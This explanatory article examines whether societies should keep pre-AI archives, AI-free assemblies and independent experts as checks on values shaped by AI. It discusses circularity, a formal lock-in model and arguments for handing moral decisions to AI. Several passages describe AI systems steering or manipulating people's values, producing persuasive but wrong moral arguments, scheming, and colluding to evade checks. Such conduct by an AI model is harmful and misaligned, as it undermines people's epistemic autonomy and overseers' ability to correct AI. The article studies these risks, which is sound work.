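# Preserving human-only and pre-AI reference points for value reflection

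## What a reference point for value reflection is

Value reflection means examining, and sometimes revising, one's own or a society's views about what matters and what is right. People have long done this through argument, religion, law and politics. Since late 2022, many have also used generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing and answer questions in fluent text. A reference point for value reflection is a source of value judgments kept free of AI influence to a stated degree, so that people can compare it with conclusions they reached with AI's help.

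A hypothetical country reconsiders whether farming fish is wrong. At the start, a fifth of its adults favour a ban. Over five years, most adults discuss the question with AI systems, members of parliament read AI summaries of research on pain in fish, and campaigners on both sides draft leaflets with AI. By the end, three fifths of adults favour a ban. Before the farms close, some citizens want to know whether people changed their minds because they learned something or because the AI systems steered them.

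Two explanations fit the facts. Perhaps the systems brought up findings about nerves and behaviour that few people knew, and prompted people who loved their dogs to ask why they had never thought about fish. Or perhaps the systems leaned towards a ban because of how their developers trained them, and gave millions of people the same framing. The opinion polls would look the same in both cases, and changing one's mind might feel the same too, since someone under a subtle influence can feel persuaded by reasons.

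A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an online essay about the flaws in human moral thinking, illustrated the difference with a number puzzle. Someone has to break a huge number into its prime factors and, after a century of computing, has found only 2 and 7. A helper suggests another divisor, which works and shows that the old answer was wrong. Then the helper hypnotizes the person, who wakes up convinced that the answer is 2 × 2 and grateful for the information. Anyone can tell the lesson from the hypnosis by multiplying the factors and checking whether they give the original number.

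Another participant objected that values may not work like this. A number has one correct factorisation however people find it, but on some views in ethics, the values a person holds after careful reflection are themselves the standard, and there is nothing else to check them against. The objection seems right, and it is a large part of the reason for wanting a reference point. Even if people can't test an answer directly, they can still check whether anyone reaches it without AI.

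### AI mediation and interim values

AI mediation means that AI takes part in informing, questioning, summarising, translating or drafting while people form a judgment. Everything in the fish example counts, including the leaflets, whose readers may never have used a chatbot. Delegation is narrower and stronger. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines it as adopting an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little deliberation. The paper describes people asking chatbots about ethical dilemmas they would once have settled with their own conscience. It also acknowledges that most studies so far measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that nobody has yet shown delegation to be widespread.

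Exposure to AI is much easier to show. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which is about one person in seven worldwide. Most of their conversations with it presumably have little to do with ethics, so the figure doesn't measure how many people get moral advice from it. But with use this widespread, a society that wants judgments AI had no part in can no longer assume it has them and must arrange for them.

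AI systems already have values when a conversation begins. A developer has to train a model to favour some answers over others and cannot wait for humanity to settle ethics first, so it picks interim values to train on. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, is a published example. Anthropic expects to revise it and thinks that parts of it may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect". For now, Anthropic asks the models to put human oversight ahead of their broader ethical judgment, because training is imperfect and any given model might hold mistaken views that people would need to find and correct. It also asks Claude to avoid taking part in harms that include the loss of human epistemic autonomy, roughly people's capacity to reach their own views.

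Interim values can pass from one model to the next. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained that Claude uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on the text. These may be sensible ways to build a consistent model, but when a person asks such a model whether its values are sound, those values help produce the answer, which limits how much the answer can establish.

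### The long reflection

Some philosophers think that people with unsettled values should take much more time before doing anything they cannot undo. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill restates an idea that he and Toby Ord have promoted as the "long reflection". This is a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the most flourishing society would be. He argues mostly from history. Writers since Plato have described perfect societies, each generation has felt sure of its own version, and later generations have found the mistakes obvious. A society that made its present ideals permanent would probably make some errors permanent too. This is called lock-in, a state in which a belief or value becomes dominant and very hard to reverse. MacAskill thinks the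 danger is near, because the decisions people make during the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) could set the course of the future indefinitely.

In a reply to Dai, Ord said he would like the period to last thousands of years and to come before superintelligence. He would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be confident that the risk was low or unavoidable. Otherwise he would let the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion continue much as it has for three thousand years, and he is wary of giving it a formal structure.

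Dai doubts that time is the main thing people lack. Dai argues that humans are easy to manipulate with flattery or with philosophical arguments that merely sound good, and that they are bad at judging their own competence in philosophy. More thinking, even with sincere help from well-behaved AI, could therefore take them further in a wrong direction. Ord accepts much of this and regards Dai's proposal as part of his own. But Ord would still make the world safe from catastrophe first, while Dai expects real safety only once most of the self-correction is complete.

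Their disagreement leaves a practical gap that reference points could help fill. If AI mediated nearly every discussion during a long reflection, the participants could drift for centuries while remaining content, and more time would not reveal the drift. One commenter on the essay credited past moral progress to a large network of people with different blind spots who caught each other's mistakes, and worried that a few prolific AI systems giving much the same answers would come to dominate it.

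### What a reference point has to do

A source can serve as a check on something only if it is independent of that thing, it bears on the question people are asking, and people can read it without that thing's help.

A new opinion poll in the fish-farming country is not independent of AI, because the respondents have just been through five years of AI-mediated debate. A pamphlet from 1975 is independent, because no model could have influenced what it says. But the pamphlet may have influenced the model, since developers train models on older human writing. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though a disagreement still gives people something to investigate.

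A reference point can be independent of AI without being relevant to the question. The country's old parliamentary debates about fishing quotas predate AI's influence, but they are of little use for deciding whether fish suffer because they concern how many fish are left in the sea. Relevant reference points are even harder to find for questions that AI itself raises. Hardly anyone before 2022 had lived with a chatbot that claims to be lonely, so what people wrote then about the duties one might owe it is largely speculation.

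A reference point can fail the remaining condition because it is too large. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about seventy years to read it all. If an AI system summarises the collection instead, the system under examination determines what its examiners see. Examiners can avoid this problem by reading a random sample or running a plain keyword search, but they will miss a good deal.

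A source that meets all three conditions still does not settle which values are right. One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay suggested tying humanity's future changes to the values of 2026, because if almost everyone later came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. The same participant recognised that earlier civilisations that did this would have made permanent the obedience of wives to their husbands. A reference point avoids that result only if people use it for comparison and treat a difference as a reason to investigate further. In the fish case, the difference might come from physiology that nobody had published by 1975, which would support the new view. If nobody could find any such reason, or if the reasons persuaded no one who encountered them away from the AI systems, people would have more reason to suspect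 the systems of steering them.

### Independence by date, by procedure and by person

There are three ways to be independent of AI, and people often confuse them. A text is independent by date if someone wrote it before generative AI was in wide use, which by convention means before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Such text is called pre-AI. A discussion is independent by procedure if the participants don't use AI in it. A person is independent if their skill doesn't depend on AI, so that they could reach and defend the same judgment if the tools disappeared. Human-only describes anything people do without AI help, at any date, so a meeting held next year without AI would be human-only but not pre-AI.

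An archive free of AI-written text does not make its readers independent of AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that keeping pre-AI text can protect a training corpus from machine-written material, but cannot make present-day human behaviour independent again, because models may have shaped that behaviour before anyone records it. Similarly, when citizens open the 1975 pamphlet after years of AI-mediated conversation, those conversations may influence what they look for in it and how they interpret its sentences.

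The date can also be less firm than it sounds. The makers of the Polish corpus relied partly on a library that files each work by literary period, and some later translations slipped through. They put the known problem texts at between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus, a small share, but at the higher figure nearly 12 million of its 3.1 billion words. The higher figure includes translations and works by people who lived past 1918. They also acknowledge some risk of further problem texts. Reporting the estimates together with the remaining risk is a good example of how to state a degree of independence.

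A room without AI has a different weakness, because organisers can't remove what participants absorbed from AI before they arrived. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to research that found a measurable amount of vocabulary typical of language models in podcasts as well as academic writing, though they caution that picking up a word is very different from handing over a decision.

Personal skill also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. A fish veterinarian who learned the trade in the 1990s might now approve two hundred AI-drafted rulings on farm licences a day. The vet still has the skill, but the system supplies the framing, the options and the default recommendation, and the vet has no time to contest them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe this as human oversight turning into a rubber stamp. We can infer little from the signatures about what the vet would have concluded from the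 animals and the water records alone.

### Three sources and three views

Three sources seem most promising, and each is strongest in one form of independence. Archives of pre-AI text offer independence by date. They resemble low-background steel, which makers of radiation detectors prize because it was made before the first nuclear tests. Researchers have begun to train "vintage" language models on text from before a chosen date. Citizens' assemblies can offer independence by procedure if their organisers limit the use of AI. These groups are chosen largely by lot, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Human experts who can still judge without AI offer independence by person, as long as they stay in practice.

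Writers disagree about whether keeping such sources is worth the effort. Some want societies to keep part of their reflection separate from AI, so that people can still notice if the systems' values are wrong. Others expect AI systems to reason better than people and favour a handoff, which would leave most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, to those systems. A third group takes a middle position and wants people and AI to reflect together.

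## The case for keeping some reflection free of AI

People and AI systems can come to agree about values without either learning anything new. This possibility is the main reason for keeping some reflection free of AI, and the argument has five steps.

1. A developer trains an AI system on interim values.
2. People use the system while they reconsider their own values, and some of them change their minds.
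3. The developer trains the next system partly on these revised views, and people who have had the same kinds of conversation judge whether that system is acceptable.
4. The new system and the public largely agree.
5. They would probably have agreed even if the interim values were mistaken, so their agreement is weak evidence that the values are sound.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In the fish-farming country, the first AI system might lean slightly towards a ban. Five years later its developer surveys users, finds that most favour a ban, and trains the next system to respect their view. A panel of citizens then reviews the new system and finds it sensible. An official could truthfully report that the public endorses the system's values, but would be counting the first system's lean twice, in the new system and in the people the first one had persuaded.

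The fifth step is the most open to dispute because it depends on how far AI moves people. Experiments have found that chatbots can shift individuals' opinions, but if the shifts are small and soon wear off, the public's agreement is worth nearly as much as before. Schools also teach values to children who grow up and vote on what schools should teach, yet few people conclude that adults' approval of the curriculum is worthless. One difference is that children also hear from parents, neighbours and other schools, which disagree with one another, while a handful of AI systems may talk to nearly everyone. The argument is therefore stronger when there are fewer AI systems and people hear less from anyone else.

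Asking people whether AI changed their minds wouldn't settle whether it did. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) reviews evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left. When the researchers asked why, people cited qualities such as knit and workmanship. Someone who came to favour a ban after talking to a chatbot could just as sincerely cite the research on fish nerves as their reason.

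### When a circular check is worthless and when it is only weaker

Epistemic circularity is relying on a source to check whether that same source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both say yes.

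In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) asked whether people can show that their own senses are reliable. Suppose researchers collect a large sample of beliefs people formed by sight and find that 97 per cent were true. Somebody had to look again to check those beliefs, even if only at a photograph. The researchers have no reason to accept their premises unless they already trust the senses in practice, although "the senses are reliable" is not one of those premises.

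Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. He held that someone who sees a tree can be justified in believing it is there without first showing that eyesight works. If so, the argument's premises are justified and support its conclusion well. But the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts the senses, since that person would doubt the premises too. Alston was uneasy about how little this achieves, and later pointed out that a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way.

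Some of Alston's critics think he allowed too much. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. She looks at it many times, and each time she notes the level it shows and concludes that the tank holds that much. From this perfect record she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks she has learned nothing about the gauge, and most people share that intuition. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) concludes that accepting Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than even he thought.

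Whoever is right about the senses, circular checks are harder to excuse for AI. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on that source. Sense perception and memory are plausibly basic, so people have to accept the circularity or give up on knowing much at all. AI systems are not basic as long as there are people and texts they haven't influenced to check them against. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. A society that let AI mediate all its moral discussion would have no such independent check and could test the AI only by relying on it.

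Using a source to check itself is worthless if the result would be the same whether or not the source was reliable. Alvin Goldman pointed out that this depends on how the source fails. If eyesight failed at random, people would form many inconsistent beliefs and notice the problem, even if they could check only with their eyes, but they might never notice a systematic error. Likewise, users will notice if a model condemns fish farming on Monday and defends it on Tuesday, but they won't notice a consistent bias from its answers alone.

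Many real checks fall somewhere in between, and an example with invented numbers shows how much weaker they can be. Suppose someone thinks an AI system's values on some question are equally likely to be sound or unsound. If they are sound, a group that reflects on the question, with or without AI, has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the system. If they are unsound, a group that reflects without AI has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing because it makes the same mistake, and a group that reflects with the system has a 90 per cent chance because the system persuades it. Agreement from the unaided group should raise the person's confidence in the values from 50 to 76 per cent, but agreement from the assisted group should raise it only to 51 per cent. The unaided group would expose unsound values seven times in ten, compared with one time in ten for the assisted group.

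People who have a specific reason to doubt a system are in a worse position. Michael Bergmann argued that someone who doubts their colour vision can't restore their confidence by looking at more colours. If citizens learned that a company with a stake in the fish-farming vote had paid for part of a model's training, they should give no weight to reassurance from that model.

Reference points don't fully remove the problem of circularity. Human moral judgment may be a basic source, meaning that nobody can vouch for it without using it. An archive may also share the mistakes of a model trained on similar texts. Still, a reference point gives people a second source whose faults are partly different, much as a second doctor does for a patient.

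### How well-meant AI could corrupt values

If the circularity argument is right, people would struggle to notice that AI had made their values worse. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, written years before ChatGPT, Dai gives reasons to think AI might do this.

Machine learning systems that do well on the kind of data they learned from often fail on unfamiliar data. "Adversarial examples", such as a slightly altered photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels as a lorry, also lead them into errors. Dai sees no reason to think human values are any different. People's sense of right and wrong works in a certain range of circumstances, and outside that range it may give answers that are close to random.

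An AI system that sincerely tried to help could take people outside that range. It might give them new powers faster than their moral development could keep up, or invent pleasures that some part of them cannot resist, like today's video games and social media but stronger. Even finding out what people want could be risky, because a system that searches millions of options for the one a person rates highest may find one that exploits a flaw in how the person rates things. The system could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expects AI to speed up the technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

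Other AI systems may corrupt values on purpose. Dai expects a world of many systems with different owners, who would gain by changing other people's values to suit themselves. Attacking is easier than defending, because an attacker can easily measure whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone could do that. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but Dai thinks this would greatly harm their moral development.

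This is an argument for keeping some, but not all, reflection apart from AI. It rests more on analogy than on evidence. People adapted their values to cities, factories and contraception without their judgments becoming random, though those changes took decades or longer, and Dai worries about speed. A harder problem is that people who stay in familiar conditions may know too little about unfamiliar ones. Villagers who had never used AI might judge well whether neighbours had treated each other fairly, but have nothing useful to say about whether someone may delete a digital copy of a person.

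### AI-free sanctuaries

In an article on the news site The Journal (2023), the legal scholar Antonio Pele made an early proposal to set some of life apart from AI. He called for "AI-free sanctuaries" and drafted provisional rights for them. People could opt out of AI support in sensitive areas, wholly or partly, for as long as they chose and without economic or social disadvantage. They would also have a right to a final decision by a human. Public authorities would work with civil society and companies to define the sensitive areas, such as education and health, and the groups, such as children, who should have little or no exposure to intrusive AI. In the same year, Pele and Mulholland (2023) argued for regulating facial recognition, partly because predatory uses of data can harm vulnerable people.

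Pele's rights would protect individuals, and any reference point the rights produced would be a by-product. It might be a poor one, because people who opt out of AI are likely to differ from those who don't in other ways. If they opposed the ban on fish farms, nobody could tell whether this was because they avoided AI or because they were older or more religious. The rule against penalties would help a little, since if people lost their jobs for opting out, only the rich and the very committed would do it. Choosing the abstainers by lot would help more, but abstaining would then be a duty or a paid task rather than the right Pele proposed.

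### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) formalizes something close to the circularity argument. In its model, the members of a group try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every member takes a noisy measurement that is right on average. A member's private estimate is the average of their own measurements so far, and their confidence in it (its precision, or one divided by the variance) grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Members also hear one another's overall estimates and combine these with their own, giving more weight to estimates held with more confidence.

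The trust matrix is a grid of numbers showing how much each member trusts each of the others. A 0 means the member ignores the other. A number between 0 and 1 means the member discounts the confidence the other reports, a 1 means the member takes it at face value, and a number above 1 means the member trusts the other's estimate more than their own.

Qiu and colleagues apply this to a group of one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences. Each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ2. The people don't talk to each other.

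The trouble comes from double counting. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's own earlier estimate. The person becomes more confident, and the AI learns the more confident estimate and repeats it to the person. Qiu and colleagues think something similar happens in practice, because developers treat human feedback as though AI had not influenced it, and users see AI as an objective third party.

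To see when this becomes dangerous, suppose every person holds one unit of confidence. The AI adds up N − 1 estimates, each with weight λ1, and each person then takes in the total with weight λ2. So each person gets back this many units:

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If the product (N − 1)λ1λ2 is below 1, the echo fades, and new measurements gradually correct the group. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate based on its early measurements. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to converge on the true number when the product is at or below 1, and has no chance of doing so when it is above 1. They also ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the estimates approached the truth, at 1.0 they headed towards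 it with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they add that people usually trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so five friends may influence someone more than a poll of five million. The same should hold for an AI system with a billion users, which can hardly give each one a weight of 0.1. Lock-in depends on the total weight the system gives its users, which Qiu and colleagues don't estimate for any real system.

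### How many people would have to ignore the AI

The following example applies the model but does not come from the paper. Suppose a town of 100 people uses one AI system, and both trust weights are 0.12. The product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, so false beliefs lock in. Each trip round the loop multiplies the echoed confidence by 1.44, so one unit grows to about 38 after ten trips.

Suppose some of the townspeople ignore the AI, while it goes on learning from them. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to groups with unequal trust by multiplying the two weights for each person and adding up the products. A person who ignores the AI adds nothing to the sum, and everyone else adds 0.0144. If 30 people ignore the AI, the other 70 bring the sum to 1.008, and lock-in occurs. If one more person ignores it, the sum falls to 0.9936, below the threshold of 1, and lock-in does not occur. Even then,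 the sum is so close to the threshold that the echo fades very slowly and people stay overconfident for a long time.

If only ten people ignore the AI, the sum is 1.296 and the other 90 lock in. The ten stay accurate because they rely on their own measurements, which keep accumulating. But the AI weights each estimate by its confidence, and the confidence of the other 90 grows exponentially. The ten supply 10 per cent of the human weight in the AI's summary in the first round, about 2 per cent by the tenth, and about 0.02 per cent by the fiftieth.

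An archive, a citizens' assembly or a group of experts would be much more like the ten than the 31. On this model, such small sources could not stop a society from locking in, but they could keep a better answer available to anyone who consulted them directly. They would make almost no difference if people heard about them only through the AI's summary.

In the model, people can also prevent lock-in without a separate group. If all 100 people reduced the weight they gave the AI from 0.12 to 0.08, the product would fall to 0.96. General scepticism might therefore do as much good as a large minority of abstainers, provided people can tell how sceptical they are being, which seems doubtful given the stockings experiment.

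The proof guarantees that a locked-in group will hold a false belief, but the error can be tiny. When 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out. If all 100 use the AI and every measurement is equally noisy, the model's equations give the town a typical final error of about 4 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement. The main danger is an early error that everyone shares, such as a bias in the AI's interim values or a faulty study that everyone read. Shared errors don't cancel out, and above the threshold later evidence gets too little weight to correct them fully.

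### Simulated debates and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 members of the public and an authority. The members took the authority to be an expert, but it only summarised their own views. The debates were about four claims from the Reddit forum Change My View, including that population decline is good for future generations and that the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round the members consulted the authority and revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

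All four debates ended with the members bunched near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The formal model does not predict this, because a group that only averages its members' views should stay near the middle if it starts there. Something else must have pushed these groups to the extremes. It may have been the language model's own opinions, or its tendency to favour popular beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues mention. The same language model also played every member, so the members had far more in common than people in any real public, and they received no new evidence during the debates. The simulations show that a loop of this kind can make copies of a language model converge, but they are much weaker evidence about people.

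Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. They used language models to extract concepts from the conversations and an algorithm to arrange about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad categories nearer the root. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. Two kinds of prayer might share a small branch, while prayer and tax might share only the root. The diversity score ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

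They first asked whether users' messages became less diverse over time. Messages to GPT-4 did, but with GPT-3.5-turbo, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts showed a statistically significant rise. Diversity also rose on two of the five other measures they tried. They suggest that users may have been learning to do more things with the models.

Qiu and colleagues' second question was whether the trend in diversity changed when a new version of a model replaced an old one. If developers train each version on more recent human data, the feedback loop should strengthen with each switch. The researchers fitted curves to the data before and after each switch and tested for a sudden change in slope, reasoning that most other influences would change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. One of the other measures turned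 upwards at one switch, though not quite significantly. They also analysed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for factors such as language and how long each person had been using the site. In this group, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were significant, and neither was for the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops happened. A new version may simply attract different uses. Their measure also doesn't fully capture what the hypothesis is about, because people can use the same concepts and still disagree. Two users who argue with a chatbot about abortion, one on each side, may produce almost the same list of concepts. The WildChat results fit the idea of a feedback loop between people and AI, but they don't show that anyone's values became locked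 in.

### What the model leaves out

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some forces work against lock-in. People check facts, and AI systems can acquire abilities that don't come from human opinion, for instance by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. In the fish-farming country, the results of a new experiment on pain could reach the AI without passing through public opinion first. But no experiment can establish how much a fish's pain matters compared with a farmer's livelihood. Supporters of a handoff expect AI to reason well about that kind of question too. If they are wrong, these forces will do more to correct factual errors than mistaken values.

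The model also assumes there is a true number to find. If values have no such independent standard, lock-in can't mean settling on something false, but it can still mean that the alternatives disappear before people have properly considered them. Qiu and colleagues point out that a society may settle on harmful beliefs even where there is no objective truth, giving slavery and racism as examples.

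The model's biggest omission may be conversation between people. In the human-AI version, each person hears only from the AI. Adding conversation would speed up the growth of the echo or leave it unchanged, because extra trust can never slow that growth in a matrix with no negative numbers. This follows from the model's assumption that members treat each other's estimates as independent evidence, without checking where they came from.

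Ambardekar distinguishes reflecting alone from reflecting socially, where people who disagree ask each other for reasons. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used psychological research, including studies like the one about stockings, to argue that reflection is unreliable. Ambardekar replies that this evidence concerns people thinking alone, and sees some grounds for optimism about people who reason together. A friend who asks where an opinion came from may learn that it came from a chatbot, and can then ask where the chatbot got it. These questions could uncover the double counting that nobody in the model notices, though the friend is less likely to ask them after hearing the same opinion from the same chatbot.

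## The cases for handing reflection to AI and for sharing it

If AI systems come to reason about ethics better than people do, keeping human reflection apart from them may only preserve human mistakes. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes this possibility seriously and favours handing control to AI systems that would revise their values when they meet good moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

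His first argument is about character. He sees little limit to how virtuous an AI could be, because developers can aim directly at compassion or honesty, whereas human evolution was not directed at making people good. He already finds current models nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, which would help with questions that are only partly moral, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition. Some of these decisions may be needed faster than any human could make them.

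His argument from past moral errors is the most awkward for anyone who wants human reference points. He quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenged readers to name one society other than their own that did not oppress people for some irrelevant trait, start unnecessary wars or approve of torture. It would be suspicious if the present generation were the first to get everything right. He suspects that one of its errors concerns wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never thought about whether their suffering matters.

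A reference point made from human values would contain the same errors. In the fish-farming country, the pamphlet from 1975 and an assembly that met without AI might both ignore fish in the open sea. An AI system that urged the country to help wild fish would disagree with both and might be right.

Bentham's Bulldog shares MacAskill's fear of lock-in and would rather let AI revise present values than make them permanent. He thinks that values nobody locks in will drift over the centuries until they look alien to people today, whether or not AI is in charge. So he doesn't count the strangeness of an AI's conclusions as a special objection to a handoff. He would rather have careful reflection guide the drift than leave it to whichever values spread best.

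This counts against obeying an archive forever, but much less against only consulting it. How much a handoff could gain is also uncertain. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a good compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. Someone who thinks people could achieve half of the best possible value by muddling through as usual has much less to gain from a handoff, and just as much to lose if it goes wrong.

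### The conditions for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand power to any current system. He lists six conditions that AI should meet first:

- Alignment: people have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, either because they behave well when they could get away with misbehaving or because researchers have examined their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the systems want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds in response to new evidence.
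- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent without very good reason.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions people give them, and vastly more capable than people before they take over most decisions.
- Testing: they have already done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on high-stakes decisions.

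Current models come closer to meeting some of these conditions than others. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking answers to moral dilemmas. The best models' answers scored between 60 and 70 per cent. Lazar's group then asked models to write the criteria, and these scored up to 89 per cent when marked against the philosophers' versions. Lazar concludes that AI can now match experts at written reasoning about a single case, or soon will.

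The models did less well on coherence. Lazar's group wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from less to more desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a version more often as it becomes more desirable. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a model not yet trained to be an assistant. They were more coherent on subjects close to those their developers had used to train them for good behaviour. Lazar gives no human score for comparison, and people might do no better.

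### Who would judge whether AI is ready

Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AI's philosophical aptitude by asking professional philosophers whether it is better at philosophy than the best humans. Such a survey is informative only if the philosophers can judge the AI systems without those systems' help. If they had spent five years using the systems to draft their papers and supply their objections, their approval would be circular, like any AI-mediated check. Even supporters of a handoff therefore have a reason to keep some independent human judges until the decision is made.

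Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using benchmarks, but these may need human judges too. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how closely their ratings of philosophical arguments match those of one person, Emery Cooper. Newer models generally rank higher. But a model that judged arguments better than Cooper would lose marks wherever the two disagreed, so this kind of ranking can't show that an AI has become a better judge than the human it is compared with.

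In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog explains how human judges might be needed only at the start. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers could therefore grade the first AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, until developers had built systems somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. He calls this the "escalating ladder".

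He gives roughly 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, by this method or another. He rates current models' answers below those of PhD students but above those of most undergraduates. He acknowledges two ways the ladder could fail. At some level, recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than producing it. Or skill might not lead to one answer, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that systems could evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires.

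Small errors could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of grading its successors soundly, and one bad round spoils all the later ones. After ten generations, the chance that every round was sound is only about 60 per cent. The errors could also start with the human graders. Lazar warns that length and style often sway human raters, and if the philosophers who grade the first generation favoured long, polished answers, they could pass that bias on to every later generation.

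Carl Shulman has proposed a method that relies less on human judges. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the best performers on questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising plan, but admits it could fail if ethics depends on having the right intuitions to start with. For example, two systems might forecast elections equally well and still disagree about how much a fish's pain matters.

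His own safeguards also suggest that human judges would be needed more than once. If a handoff comes early, he would like a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control. The delegates would have to decide whether the AI had gone wrong, and they would need evidence beyond the AI's own account. As long as people can reverse the handoff, they need some independent way to judge it. If they can't reverse it, independent judges could still find an error, but nobody could act on it.

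AI could also change after passing every test. A reader of the essay in Forethought's newsletter objected that whoever can rewrite the systems could wait for the handoff and then capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he supports a handoff only to virtuous systems, and that systems controlled by companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a system's virtue wouldn't stop someone from rewriting it. The essay suggests requiring leading models from several companies to agree on any plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. That would make capture harder, but the human investigators would need to keep their skill and independence long after the handoff.

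### Whether human reflection has special standing

A participant in an online discussion offered for debate, as one of several positions someone might hold, the view that human judgment need not be the standard. On this view, if AI systems are at least as good as the best human philosophers on familiar problems, there is no reason to expect them to go wrong more often than humans on unfamiliar ones. The conclusions human philosophers would reach have no special status, and when humans and AI disagree, the humans are more likely to have made a random mistake.

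In Lazar's coherence results, the models' preferences became less orderly outside the subjects they were trained on, which is some evidence against the claim about unfamiliar problems. But a reference point can be useful without special standing, as long as it makes partly different mistakes, as a second doctor would.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives a reason why human reflection might have special standing. He describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case, such as whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend a concept, but people may still care that it develops in their way, simply because it is theirs. Teaching ethics to an AI would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

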